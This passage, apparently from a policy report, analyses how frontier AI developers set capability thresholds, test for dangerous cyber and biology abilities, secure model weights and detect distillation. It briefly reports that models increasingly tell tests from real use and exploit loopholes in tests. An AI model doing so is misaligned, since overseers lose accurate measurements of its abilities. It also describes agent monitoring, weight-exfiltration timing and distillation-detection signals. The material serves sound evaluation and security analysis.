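The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known weapon | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can make a biological threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment |
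| Cyber | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| OpenAI's promise in April 2025 | Sufficient safeguards before release, and security controls during development | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

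Developers then test the model with its safeguards off, to learn what someone who stole the weights could do, and again with them on, to learn what an ordinary customer could extract. OpenAI approximates a determined attacker by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides beforehand which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, it can ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study.

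Evaluators then need to compare the results with what people can do without the model, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose each of five successive models makes a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the model before it. None looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth makes success about two and a half times as likely as it was at the start. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biology. But a model can then cross the threshold while adding nothing to what a rival's model already offers.

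At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. The company's leaders may accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, such as breaking into a particular test server. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have worded the task badly, supplied poor tools or stopped too soon. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

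Chance makes it even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model with a true success rate of 26 per cent on a task would still fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard, testers who see ten failures in a row cannot rule out a rate that high. An attacker may need a much lower rate. At 3 per cent, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 100 failures in a row to rule out a 3 per cent rate, and one attempt at a long cyber exercise can use 100 million tokens.

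### A simulated attack on a company network

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that begins with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect better results.

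AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the undefended network, and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. As with Kimi K3, the result applies mainly to small, weakly defended companies, and AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading too much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial systems. The warning proved right within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved later in its development) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones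 in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress. With ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. Either score is enough to show that the ability exists. Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so a company that tests a model once and then keeps training it may release a version whose abilities it has not measured.

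AISI estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If the 4.7-month rate held, a six-month-old result would understate the current length by a factor of about 2.4. The estimate is based on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can no longer measure how much more a stronger model could do.

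### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

Biological risk is harder to test because the dangerous work happens in a laboratory. A model may answer a written question about growing cells better than an expert, but a person following its advice may still contaminate the dish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this problem. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and half to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being given protocols or told which materials to use. The researchers chose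 a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous answers.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence of which group had the advantage.

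AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. It also completed more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest hindrance, no effect, and more than a doubling. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

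The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, errors a novice could not easily spot. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial's result is good evidence against the claim that any novice with a mid-2025 chatbot could make a virus, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The design could also have understated the difficulty of real weapons work, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory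 or combine the tasks into one project.

We cannot infer from the trial what models released in 2026 would do. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which is where their participants' models failed. They also tested novices, so the trial did not measure how much a model might help a trained virologist, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. It would therefore be a misuse of the trial for a developer to cite it in 2026 to show that its latest model was safe. But critics who ignored the trial and relied on written biology tests would probably overstate how much models help novices.

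### What developers do when they cannot rule a danger out

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can wait for proof of danger before restricting the model, or restrict it until there is evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the second approach in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

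OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, from preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

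OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives some idea of how much time and computing power such caution takes. After the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding, the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its monitoring procedure also favors caution. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

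On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By OpenAI's own assessment, the company had been right to act before it was sure. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards but does not forbid it from selling the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month and limited its strongest cyber abilities to selected users. The system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, described Astra as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026).

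Anthropic divides the chemical and biological threat differently, into CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The novice trial provides no evidence about these attackers, who have money and expertise. Much can also depend on where a company draws the line, because a model can add to a serious danger and still fall below the level that would trigger the strictest response.

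Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

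A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one. But if every developer makes its caution depend on what the others do, each can cite the others as its reason for going ahead. OpenAI's conditions limit this problem more than Anthropic's, at least on paper, because they require a minimum level of safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests and sets an alert below each level to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches it. This helps because tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and a test that slightly underestimates them may still set off the alert. It helps less if a model improves a great deal between tests.

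OpenAI has since moved further towards requiring evidence of safety. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company needed more time to meet its own standards.

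### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows what a company has to believe before a delay makes sense. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a developer could release a model today or spend another month on its safeguards. The delay would cost $50 million, counting lost sales and the losses of customers who would have used the model, including defenders who would have repaired their software sooner. If the model goes out today, there is some probability *p* that someone will use it in an attack that the extra month's work would have prevented. Such an attack would cause $5 billion of damage. Waiting pays when the expected damage exceeds the cost of the delay:

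*p* × $5 billion > $50 million

The break-even probability is 1 per cent. A company confident that the true probability is 0.2 per cent should release the model, since the expected damage is only $10 million. At 3 per cent, the expected damage is $150 million, and the company should wait.

In practice nobody knows *p* that precisely. Suppose the company's best guess is 1 per cent, the break-even point, but the truth could be ten times lower or higher. Waiting would waste $45 million if *p* is 0.1 per cent and save $450 million if it is 10 per cent. If the company considers 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent equally likely, the average is 3.7 per cent and the expected damage is $185 million, so it should wait, even though its best guess alone would leave it indifferent.

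However, uncertainty is not always a reason to wait. A company that gives a 90 per cent chance to the lowest figure, 9 per cent to the middle one and 1 per cent to the highest gets an average of about 0.28 per cent. The expected damage is then $14 million, so the company should release the model. Two people who accept the same range can therefore disagree about the decision because they disagree about how likely its upper end is.

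The answer also depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. Suppose it hosts the model, watches for abuse and can shut off access soon enough to prevent 80 per cent of the damage. Releasing today then risks $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the break-even probability rises to 5 per cent. Since the average estimate is 3.7 per cent, the company should release the model. If it cannot withdraw the model after release, as when it publishes the weights, the threshold remains at 1 per cent and it should wait. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, similarly argues that the stakes of misuse are fairly low for hosted models because small abuses will probably come to light before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for criminals who run many small frauds, but less so for a spy service that saves its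 best tool for one important attack. Closing the spy service's account would also not recover any data it had already stolen.

A month's delay can avert harm only if the company uses it to finish a safeguard or run a test that could change its decision. Otherwise, the company pays $50 million to postpone the same risk. Six months of delay would cost $300 million, and if they averted no more damage than the first month did, the break-even probability would rise to 6 per cent.

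The size of the harm is often the least reliable number in such a calculation. If someone claims that an attack would cost $5 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.001 per cent, which no test can distinguish from zero. A company could use such a claim to justify any delay, and a government could use it to justify any restriction. The person proposing the precaution should therefore have to explain how the attack would cause so much damage, in the same detail that testers demand when they choose a threat.

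### Objections to acting on doubt

Many critics suspect that companies call their models dangerous to make them seem powerful. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview drew this suspicion. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the claims by combining about fifteen cyber tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measured how well a model exploits known flaws, and Mythos Preview showed a large advance in that skill.

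Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Other AI tools had reportedly already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than the earlier tools.

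The suspicion was partly right about one claim and wrong about the other. A company can profit from a true warning, and the best reply to suspicion is to let outsiders check the warning. Epoch AI's check was incomplete because some of its scores came from the companies.

A related objection is that precaution protects large companies from smaller competitors. Isolated research systems, specialist testers and staff on call at all hours cost much the same whether a company has a million customers or a thousand. Capability thresholds partly address this, because a start-up whose model falls below them doesn't need these precautions. A small company with a model above the thresholds would still pay proportionately more than OpenAI, and a government that wanted competition at the frontier might have to help pay for testing.

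Precaution can also harm customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A count of prevented attacks would leave out the harm to a hospital whose software stops halfway through a job.

Others object that companies move their thresholds when a model reaches them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework while deciding whether Astra was Critical. However, OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It also judged Astra in August 2026 by a definition of Critical whose wording had not changed since April 2025.

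OpenAI's commitments at the Critical level are less clear, and vague consequences can weaken a threshold even if the threshold itself doesn't change. The 2025 text called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models. In August, OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some that did. It could argue that those requirements specified the necessary safeguards, but it did not say so in either of its August statements.

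The thresholds can also be poorly chosen from the start. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and noted that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers long before it automated their work. It also called the Critical threshold extremely high, yet OpenAI announced that Astra had met that threshold less than a year and a half after publishing it. A company may therefore need a detailed plan for a threshold as soon as it writes it, even if the threshold looks remote.

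The most serious objection is that companies assess their own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. A company's own testers know the model best and can see details that the company has good reason to keep secret, so nobody would want to exclude them. OpenAI gave Astra the rating that created more work for the company, which is some evidence of honesty, though weaker than it seems if customers take a Critical rating as a sign of quality. Outsiders most need to check the result when a developer finds, shortly before a release, that its model falls just below a threshold.

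### Review dates and outside testers

A review date keeps an uncertain judgement from becoming permanent by default. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. For a cyber test, the conditions might include the checkpoint, the tools and the number of tokens. Under that rule, AISI's April finding on Cooling Tower would have expired as soon as Anthropic had a newer checkpoint.

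A developer also needs to set a fixed date for its next review, because attackers can improve their methods while the model stays the same. AISI estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that is roughly right, it would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. A fixed date also protects customers from restrictions that remain after the reason for them has gone. If a company restricts a model because a laboratory study is unfinished, it should say when it expects the result and what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

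Outside testers use methods the developer did not choose and have less reason to want a particular result. Governments can add classified knowledge of how real attackers work. But access limits what any of them can find. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

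Auditors' independence is also a problem. Developers can influence when outsiders test a model, what they examine and what they publish, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want research into payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

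## Keeping rival states from stealing or copying a model

A developer can choose its customers only while it controls the model. It loses that control completely if someone steals the weights, and partly if a competitor uses distillation to rebuild the model's abilities from its answers. Theft would do more damage, but most of the public evidence concerns distillation.

### Five levels of security

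*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for protecting weights. RAND interviewed 32 people for it, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and could run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

The researchers collected ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other computer systems. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company that one of the researchers runs, gives the total as 38. The researchers then estimated which attackers could carry out each attack, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system at that level should withstand.

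| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist guesses a researcher's password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A criminal sends the same malicious email to thousands of firms |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A competitor pays an employee to copy files |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | An intelligence service attacks the developer along with many other companies |
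| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies | The same service has orders to get these weights, and years to do it |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It assumes that state attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public, so a developer has to defend itself against methods it has never seen. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

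Developers' public promises fall short of SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a security standard that covered criminal groups and corporate spies but not state programmes that target the company specifically, which puts the standard near SL3. Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead lists types of control, such as limits on access and outside audits.

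These documents don't show how secure any company is today. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because nobody publicly states how secure companies are. The speaker said some researchers still had model weights on their own laptops, although developers were increasingly likely to keep weights inside data centres.

Bengio and colleagues reported knowing of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. But RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Those reports concern leaks rather than break-ins by a foreign intelligence service, so they are little evidence of how well developers would withstand such a break-in.

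### How long a model takes to leave the building

RAND points out that the size of a frontier model helps the defender. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights, and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The files then take up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send them over a network is

time = 8 trillion bits ÷ connection speed

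Sending one terabyte of model files out of a company's network takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A security team that reviews its traffic once a day might miss the faster transfer until it was over. A team that took a month to notice the slower one could still stop it with two-thirds of the files unsent, and the thief would not have a working model. Limiting connection speed gives less protection if the thief compresses the files, because there is less data to send.

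Anthropic's May 2025 standard includes limits on outgoing data. These limits are hard to apply to a whole service because it has to send answers to its customers. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so a connection of 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. A developer therefore has to set a separate limit for each machine that holds the weights, based on how much that machine needs to send.

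A limit on network traffic fails if copies of the weights exist elsewhere, such as on a researcher's laptop. RAND notes that most people who work with a model need to use its weights but not to read the files freely. The developer can give them an interface that runs the model and returns results without exposing the weights. This also protects against a dishonest employee, who could get past a password or a firewall.

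### What an engineer took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's release in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it seem that he was at the office. In one document, his company wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

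The secrets covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list doesn't include model weights, so strict protection of the weights alone would not have stopped Ding. A slow connection would not have stopped him either. If his files averaged one megabyte each, he could have sent 1,000 of them over a 1-megabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

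Knowledge of how to build a model is even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 method to techniques for improving AI systems and finds 44 ways to steal them. An engineer can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, or a visitor can read them from a screen.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the verdict in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme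 only in late 2023, months after he had stopped uploading.

The trade secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced to one day short of 12 months in prison, and that Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for his conduct. At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen". He had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Both sides have appealed.

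Ding's case is therefore good evidence that one employee can take a great deal from a leading AI company for a year, but weak evidence that the Chinese state sent him. Whether it did should matter a lot to a government deciding whether to punish China. It may matter less to an AI company's security team, which has to stop the copying whatever the motive.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. The department said MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions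 Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

The sanctions are consistent with the partial acquittal because they rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which lets the State Department act against significant theft of trade secrets without proving to a jury that the thief meant to help a government. This makes sanctions quicker than a prosecution and more useful against companies that American courts can't reach. It also means that MiraclePlus was on the sanctions list before any court had examined whether it invested in Zhisuan.

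### Whom to vet

Cases like Ding's have led to calls for AI companies to vet foreign staff more closely. A serious argument for considering nationality is that a state can pressure its citizens abroad through relatives at home, as the operator who looked for informants with family in Xinjiang presumably planned to do. A company cannot protect those relatives, and an employee under threat may be too frightened to report it.

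However, nationality does not reliably predict who will steal. Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, the year before he began copying files. US export controls do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban on foreign persons would not have covered him.

A rule aimed at citizens of rival states would have missed Peter Williams, who is from Australia, a close American ally. He stole eight undisclosed software exploits from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The exploits went to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Williams received 87 months in prison (Foley & Lardner, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*), about seven times Ding's sentence.

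Ding's behaviour was a better warning sign than his nationality. He was moving files to a personal account and running a company he had not disclosed, and his badge was used in one country while he was in another. A developer can look for such signs in everyone with access to sensitive material, including citizens of its own country. It can also check for debts and foreign ties, and limit each person's access to what the job requires.

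Excluding all foreign researchers would deprive American developers of a large share of their skilled staff, many of them born in China. It could also help the rivals it was meant to weaken, because a researcher who loses her job over her nationality may take her knowledge to a competitor abroad. People with valuable experience also move lawfully. Lu Qi, who founded MiraclePlus, had been a senior executive at Microsoft before the Chinese company Baidu recruited him in 2017 to run its AI work. A government that wants to limit the spread of such knowledge has reason to encourage researchers to stay by making it attractive to do so.

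### What a distillation campaign looks like

A company can distil a model without having an employee inside the developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
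| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

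The three totals add up to about 16.5 million, which fits the overall figure. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of that sum, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than one per cent. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported the figures as Anthropic's claims, which outsiders can't check without Anthropic's logs.

The average is about 690 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The content may look ordinary too. Anthropic's example is a request that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any bank might send such a request, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

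Some requests had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives the student model an explanation to imitate as well as an answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the student attempts a task many times and is adjusted towards the attempts that Claude scores highest.

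Because Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

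### Detection and its mistakes

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of copying that US agencies want providers to look for. They include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. Constant activity by itself proves little, because so many legitimate companies now run automated agents overnight.

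A calculation with mostly invented numbers shows how hard it is to judge accounts one by one. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so more than four-fifths of the flagged accounts will be honest. Looking for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, works better because thousands of unrelated customers are unlikely to use the same card.

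These errors matter because the agencies recommend that providers secretly move suspected operators to a weaker model, limit how deeply the model reasons, or vary its answers so that they are less useful for training. Secrecy makes sense against a real campaign, since an operator who knows he has been caught will open new accounts. But an innocent hospital or software company would pay for one model and receive another without knowing why its results were worse. Providers should make secret changes only when they have strong evidence, and use an identity check when they have only a suspicion.

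Anthropic says that it has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types of account that fraudulent customers had exploited most often. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing helps to expose campaigns that use several services, but a mistake by one provider could lead all of them to cut off an honest company.

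### Accusations and replies

Before Anthropic complained, OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek was using sophisticated distillation techniques on its models, according to IIPLA's *China’s Coordinated Assault on U.S. Intellectual Property Demands Robust Government Response*, an article arguing for stronger government action. The complaint is somewhat more credible because two competitors made it, although both would gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

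The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic identified. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. They describe resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

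Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they do not say so. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use, so distilling it hardly extracts a restricted ability. These problems are a reason not to rely on every item in the lists, but they don't refute the accusation.

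*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The ministry said that distillation was common practice everywhere and that the accusations showed "double standards". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency. DeepSeek's researchers had addressed part of the charge earlier, when they told the referees of their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that its underlying model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

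The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic and the US agencies also say, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts and resellers. The charge of double standards is stronger. American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A company with that history can still object to fraud against its service, but it is in a weak position to claim that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself.

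### When distillation becomes a security matter

Distillation is a security matter as well as a commercial one if it ends up harming a country's defence or its people. Anthropic argues that copied models probably lack the original's safeguards, and that foreign developers can pass the models' abilities to armies, intelligence services and police. If the developers also publish the weights, those abilities spread beyond any government's control.

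This argument works for some abilities but not others. The US agencies say that Alibaba distilled customer service dialogue and that DeepSeek took creative writing and legal work. Nobody's defence depends on these. Coding and tool use are different, because an agent needs both to break into a network. The most worrying example is Moonshot's Kimi K3. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and the agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

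Nobody has shown that the Claude data improved Kimi K3's ability to attack networks. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and researchers were already testing Kimi K3 by August, so Moonshot could have used the data only late in training. Late training can add a good deal of skill, but Moonshot might have reached the same result with other data. Moonshot is also responsible for the missing safeguards, since a developer that trained a model entirely by itself could release it with equally weak ones.

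Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines US controls on advanced chips by giving Chinese developers another way to catch up. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls remain worthwhile. Both points are plausible, but together they make the case for the controls hard to test, because supporters could read slow Chinese progress as evidence that the controls work and fast progress as evidence that distillation had bypassed them. Anthropic has long supported the controls, so it should say what evidence would change its mind.

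### How much of China's progress it explains

The US agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests is a much better measure of how hard the companies tried than of how much their models improved. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the agencies accuse all six companies together of taking billions of tokens. Even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of V3's training text.

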